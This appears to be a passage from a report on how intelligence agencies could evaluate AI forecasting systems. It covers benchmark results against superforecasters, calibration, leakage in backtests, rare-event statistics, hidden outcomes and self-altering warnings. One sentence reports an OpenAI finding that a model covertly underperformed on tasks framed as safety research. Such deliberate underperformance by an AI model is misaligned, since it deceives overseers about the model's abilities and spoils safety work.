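| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny, with a p-value of 0.935. In spring, when the teams shared 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, equivalent to the bots giving between 5% less and 2% more probability to what happened than the professionals did. This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench provides, because both sides answered the same questions in the same season. It also partly answers Good Judgment's complaint about teamwork, since the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a place where humans still won by a large margin, which was true of the 2025 results but no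 longer holds.

The best individual humans may still forecast better than bots. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Adding more bots to the bot team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup, which gets more attention, is an open contest in which humans and bots compete each season on about fifty questions. Alexander reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) that an AI had won a seasonal cup for the first time.

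With so few questions and so many entrants, luck strongly affects who comes first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The win is a milestone, but an agency would learn more from the FutureEval scores.

### Calibration is a separate result

These rankings mix calibration with discrimination, and there is much less public evidence on calibration alone.

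Cassi told the institute that it does not recalibrate its forecasts, because current models are already broadly well calibrated, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. That is a developer's impression, without figures. Metaculus has measured the matter on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. It used a correction called Platt scaling, where $f$ is the original probability and $t$ the adjusted one:

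$$\ln\frac{t}{1-t} = a\,\ln\frac{f}{1-f} + b$$

When $b$ is 0, this is the formula Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian analysts. A nonzero $b$ also allows for a forecaster who says "yes" too readily in general. The correction improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The Canadian analysts' calibration error was also 0.016, so the bots of 2025 seem to have been about as miscalibrated as the analysts, at least in the ways this formula can fix.

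AIA Forecaster applies Platt scaling as its final step, presumably because its raw probabilities needed correcting. Today's bots are more accurate than those of 2025 and may also be better calibrated. An agency should still ask for calibration figures, because a high leaderboard rank does not show how well calibrated a bot is.

### Forecasting or copying the market?

A market price is an excellent forecast, and entrants on ForecastBench receive one with every market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions.

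Dominus tested what prices contribute by comparing the results of the institute's own basic models, which have no access to news, with and without the price. The models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, slightly better than the models did with it.

Dominus then compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market. In so many comparisons, a few forecasters will look better than the market by luck, so Dominus used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. With the correction, 442 forecasters were clearly worse than the market and none was clearly better. Without it, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) looked better than the market. Dominus argues that these two should be tested without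 the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it ranked so high on much of the same data.

The test was also harder than it looks, because forecasts were compared with the price on the day they were due, which was about ten days newer than the price in the prompt and noticeably more accurate. Some of the 442 may have beaten the price they received but lost to the later one. However, a system with web access could have looked up the newer price, so the standard is fair for the strongest entrants. The humans also had the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

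Good Judgment reports that in a Financial Times test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its written reasoning for one meeting, the system had relied heavily on market trackers.

By contrast, the founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Both findings can be right. A trader bets only where the price looks wrong, while a ForecastBench entrant has to answer every question, and half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A system could be good at spotting a few wrong prices and still add nothing on the average question.

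### How a backtest leaks

Live tests are slow, so developers often use backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if it did not know the outcomes. Keeping the outcomes from the model is difficult, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of leakage.

A search limited to pages dated before an event can still reveal its outcome. Suppose that in 2025 an evaluator wants to know what probability a model would have given in September 2024 to the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo winning that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. The evaluator picks a model whose training data supposedly end before the announcement, and limits its search engine to pages dated January to September 2024. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the group's name with this limit, they got a page dated January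 14, 2024 that mentioned the prize. Somebody had probably updated the page without changing its date. A model that read the page could answer 99% and earn a nearly perfect squared error of 0.0001, while a model without it might sensibly have answered 3%, for an error of 0.94.

Even if that page were deleted, the model could still pick up hints of the answer. The search engine dates from 2025, and its ranking may favour groups that have since become famous. The model may also know about events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a November 2023 summit once the researchers told it that its cutoff was November. They concede that it might have guessed the date from earlier reports. The question is also a clue, because someone writing it in 2025 is much more likely to think of the group that won than of one that lost.

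Choosing only questions that already have final answers can also reveal those answers through logic alone. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can have a final answer in 2024 only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a widely used set by Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10% of those in a set by Tao and colleagues.

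Even a small amount of leakage can matter when forecasters' scores are close. AIA Forecaster's developers reported a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for superforecasters. They detected leakage in 1.65% of search results. If leaks had turned 3% of the system's answers from average to perfect, that would account for its lead. The developers also ran a live test on 64 market questions. The system scored 0.100, but the sample was too small to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

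Paleka and colleagues do not prove that leakage inflated any particular claim, and they found fewer such problems in ForecastBench than elsewhere. Their warnings about extrapolation also apply to live tests, because many outcomes in the same period depend on one event. Suppose that 100 questions all depend on an evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. The gambler's score is worse on average but beats the honest forecaster's half the time. It is unclear whether current systems behave this way. An agency can protect itself by choosing a system that has done well in several separate periods, instead of the one that scored best in the latest period.

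### From public questions to classified ones

Scores on ForecastBench's market questions are a poor guide to how well a system would answer classified questions, which usually have no market price to copy. FutureEval is a better guide because its bots could not see the professionals' answers, though they could still search the web for related markets and commentary.

Classified sources could improve an AI forecaster's answers, but an adversary may have planted them, a danger that public tests barely cover. There is some evidence that models accept sources too readily. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models as adjudicators and found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to take search results at face value, without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. Such a model might also take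 a double agent's report at face value. An agency could test for this by adding known deceptions from old cases to the material.

Base rates also differ between public tests and agency questions. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring FutureEval tournament resolved "yes", as did 29% of those that Bosse and colleagues generated. The rate was 18% among the American warnings that Stastny and Lehner studied, and it will be far lower for some threats. Suppose an AI forecaster is trained on questions with a base rate of 30%, and is given evidence that is 3.5 times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. It should forecast 60%. If the true base rate on the agency's questions is 5%, the same evidence justifies only about 16%, so a system that was perfectly calibrated on public questions would raise far too many alarms.

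Because the Brier score is insensitive to rare events, it can also rank the wrong system first. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the 50% questions scores about 0.125. One that does no better than the base rate on the rare events but is moderately good on the 50% questions scores about 0.10, which is lower and therefore better. An agency worried about surprise attacks would want the first forecaster.

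A system on a classified network may have no web access and may run an older model. When AIA Forecaster's developers removed its search tool in a live test, its Brier score became 3.6 times as bad. If the comparison is with its live score of 0.100, the score without search was about 0.36, which is worse than answering 50% every time. An agency would presumably let the system search classified files instead, but no public test shows how well that works. The model's own knowledge also goes out of date. On Daily Oracle, a backtest built from news stories, models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Paleka and colleagues have doubts about that test's questions, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

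Officials would also choose different questions from those in the public tests. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench and found that 3,353 concerned security. Of those, 3,220 came from ACLED templates, such as whether a country will have more riots than usual, and only 133 came from markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term, so these tests have hardly measured how well AI forecasters answer questions such as whether an alliance will survive the next five years.

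An agency also can't assume that a model will perform to its full ability on every task. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on tasks framed as safety research.

### Testing on an agency's own archive

An agency could avoid several of these problems by backtesting on its own files. An outcome that has never been published cannot be in a model's training data or turn up in a web search. Intelligence archives contain many such outcomes, including the results of secret negotiations and weapons tests.

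The agency would pick a past date, say March 1, 2019, and copy only the documents it held on that day. Someone who does not know what happened next would write the questions, or the agency could reuse questions that officials asked at the time. The AI forecaster would answer them on a closed network, using only the copied files. A cleared adjudicator would check the answers against later files. Bosse and colleagues found that a human needed 13 minutes on average to resolve a question carefully with open sources. At that pace, 300 questions would take about 65 hours, though working with secret files would probably take longer.

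Language models could also write the questions. Bosse and colleagues built a system that produced 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts. They estimate that about 4% were unusable, compared with roughly 8% at Metaculus. In an archive, such a system would have to use only documents that predate the chosen day.

The adjudicator should score published and unpublished outcomes separately. The training data of a model trained in 2026 will include reports of a coup that was front-page news in 2020, so a good answer about that coup isn't evidence that the model can forecast. If the model does much better on published outcomes than on unpublished ones of similar difficulty, leakage of the outcomes into its training data is a likely reason.

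A model can infer some secret outcomes from later public events. For example, a government's decision in 2021 to prepare an invasion may still be classified, but a model that knows the invasion happened in 2022 can infer the decision. The agency would have to remove questions of this kind or count them as published. General knowledge of the period can also help a model. FutureSearch, where Bosse and colleagues work, notes in its backtests that a model trained closer to the test date may search more effectively because it knows the recent news, even if it knows none of the outcomes.

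An agency's archives can also reveal how past events turned out. Analysts correct old database entries, and a file on an event that happened is usually thicker than a file on one that did not. To test a forecaster on past events, the agency would need the original versions of its documents, with the dates on which it received them. It would also need a search tool that does not rank old documents by their later importance. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word-matching, which avoids this ranking problem but may find fewer relevant documents.

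The Sudan problem is harder to avoid. An agency may learn from a defector, years later, that a leader ordered an assassination, but if no order was given, there is nothing to find. If the test includes only questions with known answers, the answer to nearly all the questions about secret orders will be "yes", and a model could score well on them by always answering "yes". Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions where the evaluator could have confirmed either answer. An agency that applied this rule to its archive would have to leave out many of the questions it most needs help with.

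## Rare events and outcomes only partly known

An agency that tests an AI forecaster, whether on its archive or on live questions, will still face two statistical problems. Many of the events it cares about most hardly ever happen, and the outcomes it learns about may not be typical of the rest. Drug regulators, doctors, seismologists and weather forecasters have worked on these problems for decades. Agencies can borrow most of their methods, though each method adds an assumption.

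### How many forecasts it takes

The AI forecaster in the earlier example puts the yearly chance of a coup at 1% in each of 100 stable countries. If the countries are independent and the true rate is $p$, the probability of a year with no coups is $(1-p)^{100}$. That falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so a rate three times the forecast is still plausible after a year with no coups. More generally, if none of $n$ cases produces an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. If none of 3,000 patients has the side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about one in a thousand.

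Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes far more than 100 forecasts. If the agency accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the 1% figure, and wants an 80% chance of catching a true rate of 2%, the usual approximation gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.842\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}}{0.02 - 0.01}\right)^2 \approx 800$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Among 800 forecasts, a 1% rate produces about 8 events and a 2% rate about 16, and a cutoff of 13 comes close to meeting both targets. With 100 countries, collecting that many forecasts takes eight years. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about ten times as many.

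As in the example of the border wars, a forecaster can be well calibrated at 1% without any skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The second forecaster is much more useful but looks badly calibrated, because one in five front-runners won when the forecast was one in ten.

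### Scoring small probabilities

For the conclave, the second forecaster's Brier score is better, but only by 14%. The same forecaster's logarithmic score, or log score, is better by 43%. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. It is measured in nats and, like the Brier score, is proper.

The two rules differ most at small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 3%, a forecaster who states something else can expect these penalties on top of the score for stating 3%:

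| Stated probability | Extra Brier score | Extra log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0009 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.0049 | 0.037 |

The columns use different scales, so it is fairer to compare each penalty with the expected score for a forecast of 3%. Stating 1% instead worsens the expected Brier score by about 1.4% and the expected log score by about 10%. The Brier penalty is the same for 1% and 5%, because both are two percentage points from the true probability. A forecast of 1% gets the larger log penalty because it is too low by a factor of three.

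Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability, provided the event is less likely than not. They use a true probability of 0.1%, close to seismologists' estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. At that probability, the Brier score would rank a forecast of zero above one of 0.3%. *The problem with the Brier score* calls such a ranking a mistake, because people judge small probabilities by ratios. I think that goes slightly too far.

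Whether the ranking is a mistake depends on the task. Serafini and colleagues recommend choosing a score to suit the task, and suggest the log score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in a system that raises alarms.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for extreme risks, but notes that a forecaster who declares something impossible can never recover if it happens. One such answer makes the average score infinite. An agency would have to forbid answers of 0% and 100%, but limits set too far from those extremes also worsen the score. If the true chance is 0.1%, a system that never goes below 2% roughly triples its expected log score.

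Changing the scoring rule does not add information. When one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 3%, the Brier and log scores both rank them only by how often the event happens. The 3% forecaster does better on the Brier score if the observed frequency is above 2%, and on the log score if it is above about 1.8%. After 100 cases without an event, the 1% forecaster does better on both, even if the true probability is 3%.

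Agencies can learn more from each question by asking for a quantity, such as the number of deaths in a conflict, instead of a yes or no. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models for five percentiles of each forecast, from the 10th to the 90th. They scored the answers with a rule that in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. The questions were about the future of simulated worlds from a strategy game, so no model could have seen the answers.

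On the longest forecasts, models with higher general capability did worse (a rank correlation of −0.42 across 28 models). On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, scored with the Brier score, the more capable models did better (+0.45). They had detected rapid growth and raised their upper estimates to match, but those estimates were far too high when the growth stopped. Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,339 sets of American measles records. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

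The finding shows that yes-or-no scores can hide serious errors about extremes, but not that capable models miss disasters, because these errors exaggerate danger. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) likewise notes that forecasts can pass standard calibration checks and still be unreliable for extreme events.

### Correlated crises

The figure of 800 assumes independent events, but a coup in one country can encourage officers next door, and one financial crisis can shake a dozen governments. If the countries fall into regions of $m$ countries, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same region, then $n$ forecasts are worth only

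$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 countries in each region and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 800 forecasts are worth about 276. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but here it means that a coup in one country raises the chance in each of its neighbours from 1% to about 11%. The agency would need about 2,300 forecasts, or 23 years of them, even if each year were independent of the last.

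Evaluators can get more forecasts by pooling more countries or more kinds of event, but they must then assume that the forecaster errs in similar ways across all of them. Suppose half the countries have a true coup risk of 0.2% and half have 1.8%. A forecaster who says 1% everywhere is calibrated across the pool but wrong about every country. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual split of the Brier score into calibration and discrimination was designed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. A base rate means little when the questions range from share prices to wars. They propose calculating the split for mixed questions by averaging over different ways of grouping the possible answers, but forecasts on any one topic may still be poor when the average is good.

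A forecaster's good record on more common events may not carry over to rare ones. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, report that IARPA's tournament deliberately used questions about events that experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows how quickly. They were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" because success in tournaments is weak evidence of an ability to forecast catastrophes. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the programme's researchers never claimed otherwise, and that even Taleb's precautions require rough probabilities, because no government can afford to prepare for every imaginable disaster.

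Both sides have a point, but when events are rare, most warnings can be false alarms even if the forecaster is skilled. In an illustration by Tetlock and colleagues, a superforecaster who warns of half the events that happen also warns of 16% of those that don't. If the same rates held for coups with a 1% base rate, 10,000 yearly forecasts would include 100 coups. The forecaster would catch 50 of them and raise 1,584 false alarms, so only about 3% of the warnings would be right.

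### Precursors and long archives

An agency can also score forecasts of precursors, which are more common events that tend to come before the rare one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest small skirmishes in the South China Sea as possible early signs of a larger war. Karger and colleagues advise choosing precursors that are closely linked to the final event but not to one another, so that each adds new information. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find precursors. Experts draw up simplified networks of questions whose answers would change the probability of the final event.

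Using precursors adds the assumption that the link between precursor and event is known. If a country never attacks without first mobilising, has a 5% chance of mobilising in a given year, and goes to war after 20% of mobilisations, its yearly chance of war is 1%. By the same formula as before, about 150 forecasts are enough to tell a 5% chance of mobilisation from a 10% chance, far fewer than 800. But to tell whether mobilisation leads to war 20% or 40% of the time, the agency needs about 29 mobilisations, which at a 5% rate take about 580 forecasts to collect. Precursors therefore make forecasts of mobilisation much quicker to check, but checking how often mobilisation leads to war is still almost as slow as before.

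Historical archives can supply more mobilisations if the link has stayed the same and the records are comparable, but neither is safe to assume. Hales (1987), in *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program*, reports that the number of tornadoes recorded in the United States rose sharply in the 1950s, after the government set up a storm forecasting programme, while the number of deadly tornadoes hardly changed. Hales concludes that most of the rise came from better reporting. Similarly, an intelligence archive may contain more secret weapons programmes after 1990 than before because satellites improved.

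Another mistake is to judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, although an appeal later cleared the scientists. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show the problem with a simulation. Across all outcomes, a forecaster who made the best possible use of the evidence had an average squared error of 0.67, while an "extremist" whose predictions were always far too high had one of 6.96. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

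An inquiry after a surprise attack examines only a case in which an attack happened, so it may reward an analyst or AI forecaster that always predicts war. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by the probability stated, then checking how often the events in each group happened. To do that, the agency has to know the outcome of every event in the group.

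### When only some outcomes come to light

In medicine, verification bias arises when doctors don't confirm the test results of all patients. A common test for prostate cancer measures a protein in the blood, and doctors normally recommend a biopsy only if the level is high. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains, they therefore have little information about cancer in men with low levels. The test then appears to miss fewer cancers than it really does. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

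Secrecy can also make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI forecaster gives a 20% chance that a government will secretly approve an arms sale, and does this for 100 governments. Twenty approve a sale and 80 don't. Approved sales lead to shipments and payments that the agency can detect, so it learns of 90% of the approvals but confirms only 40% of the cases where no sale was approved. It can then score 50 forecasts, and 18 of those, or 36%, ended in approval, which makes the 20% forecasts look too low.

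| | Happened | Did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome known to the agency | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Outcome unknown | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| All forecasts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Among the known outcomes, 18 of 50 events happened, or 36%. The agency would conclude that its forecaster's probabilities were much too low, but raising the forecasts from 20% to 36% would make them much less accurate. More forecasts of the same kind would not help, because even with 10,000 of them, the rate among known outcomes would still be 36%.

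The agency can't see the second row of the table, so it knows only that 18 events happened, 32 didn't and 50 are unknown. If none of the unknown events happened, the true rate is 18%, and if all of them did, it is 68%. The data alone are compatible with any rate in that range, including the forecast of 20% but also 30% or 60%.

A forecaster's score can change a lot when the search for outcomes changes, as it did for storm warnings in Oklahoma. The National Weather Service counts a storm warning as correct only if somebody reports severe weather in the area. In 1983 its Oklahoma City office began contacting people after storms to ask what had happened, but only in counties it had warned. The share of its warnings that counted as false alarms fell from 80% in 1982 to 51% in 1983 and 35% in 1985. Hales credits part of the improvement to better science and technology, and a significant part to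 the surveys. The surveys also made the office appear to miss a smaller share of storms, because they added many storms to the record, all of which it had predicted.

Thinly populated areas had the opposite problem. Lincoln County, Colorado, received 205 warnings between 1976 and 1979, but people there reported only four severe events. Many of the warnings may have been right, but nobody was there to see the hail. Hales worried that offices would protect their scores by warning such places less often. An agency that scored only confirmed outcomes could similarly push its forecasters towards countries where it has good sources.

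Hales proposed a separate score for the most severe storms, which are harder to overlook. Agencies could likewise focus on events too large to hide, such as invasions, but they would then learn little about forecasts of secret decisions.

### Audits, weights and bounds

A random audit is the most reliable remedy. The agency picks some of its unresolved questions at random and investigates them as thoroughly as it can, regardless of the forecast or how dull the question looks. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) similarly argued that random testing would do more than stronger assumptions to help count infections when health services were testing mainly people who seemed ill.

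In the arms-sale example, investigations are expensive, so the agency might investigate only 20 of the 50 unknown cases, drawn at random, and find that one sale went ahead. Scaled up, that suggests that 2.5 of the 50 went ahead, and a true rate of 20.5%. Allowing for chance in the draw, the 95% range is 19% to 28%, compared with 18% to 68% before the audit.

The calculation assumes that a full investigation always finds the answer. If investigators cannot resolve six of the 20 cases, between one and seven of the 20 sales may have gone ahead. The estimate then ranges from 20.5% to 35.5%, before allowing for chance. This range is still informative, and the unresolved cases show how often the agency's best efforts fail.

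Without an audit, the agency can give more weight to the kinds of case it rarely verifies. Suppose it made 50 forecasts about an open country and verified the outcomes of 40, finding that the event happened in four. It also made 50 about a closed country and verified ten, finding that the event happened in three. The raw rate is 7 in 50, or 14%. But each verified case from the open country represents 1.25 cases, and each from the closed country represents five, so the weighted total is 4 × 1.25 + 3 × 5 = 20 events in 100 forecasts, or 20%.

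This weighting works only if, within each country, events and non-events are equally likely to become known. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses weights of this kind for medical tests and makes the corresponding assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random". The assumption fails in the arms-sale example, where approvals become known more often than refusals. If the agency had verified half the cases there and so weighted each known case by two, the rate would still be 36%.

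The assumption can also fail when the person who decides what to investigate knows something that is not in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who knows unrecorded facts about a case and whose decisions determine which outcomes are observed. An intelligence officer who orders an investigation on a hunch creates the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that testing a medical model only on patients with known outcomes can give a badly wrong estimate of how it will perform on other patients.

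Weighted estimates are also unreliable when events are few. The three events in the closed country each count as five, making up 15 of the weighted total of 20, so one more would raise the estimated rate by five percentage points. The prostate-test study similarly found the standard medical corrections inadequate when a test had missed few cases.

If the agency can neither audit nor defend a set of weights, it should report the bounds, which it may be able to narrow. For example, if it is confident that it learns of at least 80% of approved arms sales, its 18 known approvals mean there were at most 22.5 in total, which cuts the range from 18–68% to 18–22.5%. The narrower range depends on the 80% figure, but anyone who doubts that figure can substitute another. The Canadian researchers instead gave ambiguous outcomes values such as 0.5, which is convenient but hides how much the score could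 change.

### Wrong answers and late ones

Even a verified outcome may be wrong. If adjudicators record a share $a$ of the events that happen, and wrongly record an event in a share $b$ of the cases where nothing happened, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{r - b}{a - b}$$

where $r$ is the recorded rate. Say that 5% of suspect sites really hide weapons work, and that inspectors recognise 80% of these but wrongly accuse 3% of the innocent ones. The recorded rate is 6.85%, so a correct forecast of 5% looks too low. If the agency knew both error rates, it could recover the 5%. If it knew only that wrongful accusations ran somewhere between 1% and 5%, the true rate could be anything from 2.5% to 7.4%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) works out ranges of this kind for COVID-19, where researchers were unsure both who got tested and how accurate the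 tests were.

When events are rare, false records of them can outnumber the real cases. If the true rate is 0.1% and adjudicators get 1% of all outcomes wrong, they record events about 1.1% of the time, and roughly nine in ten of those records are false. A forecaster would then get its best expected score by stating 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Paleka and colleagues similarly point out that when some outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster can get a better log score by keeping its answers away from zero. They cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions.

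Deception is worse, because the errors are not random. When a lie fools both the adjudicator and some forecasters, any forecaster who doubted it gets a worse score than those who believed it. If the adjudicator wrongly concludes that a weapons programme doesn't exist, a forecast of 5% that it exists has a squared error of 0.0025, while a forecast of 50% has 0.25. No formula can correct the scores without some idea of how often the adjudicator is deceived. The agency's best protection is to settle at least some questions with evidence the forecaster never had, such as a later inspection, and to hide the forecast from the adjudicator, who might otherwise lean towards it.

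An agency should also check outcomes to the same standard of evidence whether the forecast was high or low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray test, and for the other 74 the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. Using a better test for positive results than for negative ones makes a scan look more accurate than it is. An agency would make the same mistake if it sent agents to check its high forecasts but only read the newspapers to check its low ones.

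Some outcomes become known only years later, when a government opens its files or a defector talks. These outcomes are useful but not a random sample, because defectors mostly reveal events that did happen and governments choose which files to open.

Outcomes discovered late can still help to correct recent scores. If the agency has kept dated records, it can look back at events from 2010 and find, say, that it had learned of only 60% of them within two years. If it has so far learned of 18 events from 2024, it might then expect about 30 in the end. This estimate assumes that secrets emerge at the same pace now as they did then, and it leaves out events that never come to light.

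### A single forecast of 1%

None of these methods can validate a 1% forecast of a unique event. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 1% chance that a standoff will end in the use of a nuclear weapon, and the standoff ends peacefully. A peaceful end was 99% likely if the forecast was right and 90% likely if the true chance was 10%, so the outcome favours 1% over 10% by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. It also favours a forecast of zero over both. If a weapon had been used, the evidence would have favoured 10% over 1% by ten to one, but it would not have proved the forecast wrong, because events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen.

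The log score and the Brier score can't show whether a forecast gave the right probability for a single standoff. Under a proper scoring rule, the true probability gets the best score only on average, and one event does not provide an average. Even a perfect investigation of the outcome would not show how often the same standoff would have ended in disaster if it could be repeated.

An agency can check this forecast only as part of a group. The group could be the system's other 1% forecasts, its forecasts about other standoffs, or its forecasts about the same two governments. The system might do well on one group and badly on another, and the outcome of the standoff would not show which group was the right comparison.

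## Forecasts that change what they predict

The methods for rare and hidden events all assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but agencies issue warnings in the hope that they will. When a warning may have changed what happened, an agency can know the outcome for certain and still be unable to tell whether the forecast was good, as with the neighbour that mobilised after a 70% forecast.

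Long before machines made forecasts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change how people behaved and so invalidate itself. Later scholars replied, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the announcement. In principle, some figure will still be correct after everyone has heard it, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

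In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning and named it performative prediction. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) informally defines a prediction problem as performative if the act of predicting influences the outcomes. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating, because drivers avoid roads where they expect jams. A forecast that a bank will fail can be self-fulfilling, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field look for algorithms whose models work well under the conditions those models create.

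An agency often wants its forecast to prove wrong because it hopes to prevent the event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical parallel, in which the point of predicting an illness is to prevent it.

### The warning paradox

Suppose that a hostile state has a 60% chance of attacking if its neighbour does nothing, and a 15% chance if the neighbour mobilises. An AI forecaster correctly works out the first figure and announces 60%. If every warning leads to mobilisation, the chance of an attack is now 15%, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is

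$$0.15 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.85 \times 0.6^2 = 0.33$$

A forecaster that always answers 50%, whatever the evidence, scores 0.25. An agency that chose forecasters by score would drop one whose estimates of the danger were exactly right and use this one instead.

Announcing 15% would not help, because nobody mobilises on a forecast that low. The chance of an attack would stay at 60%, and the expected score would be 0.44. No forecast can be right here, because a low one leaves the chance of an attack at 60% and a high one cuts it to 15%. The argument made by Morgenstern's critics requires a response that changes smoothly with the forecast, but this government either mobilises or doesn't.

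A forecaster can still look accurate over many crises. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however forecasts affect events, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Something similar can happen here. Suppose the government mobilises when the forecast is 50% or above, and the chance of an attack is 60% without mobilisation and 15% with it. If the forecaster answers 49% in seven crises and 50% in two, the expected number of attacks is 7 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.15 = 4.5, or one for every two crises. An evaluator who grouped these forecasts together would find them almost perfectly calibrated, although the government had received no effective warning in the seven crises that each had a 60% chance of an attack.

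Writers on intelligence call the basic problem the warning paradox, in which a successful warning removes the evidence that it was needed. The American warning analyst Cynthia Grabo notes in *Warning Intelligence* that successes can go unnoticed even inside the government, while the public remembers failures such as Pearl Harbor.

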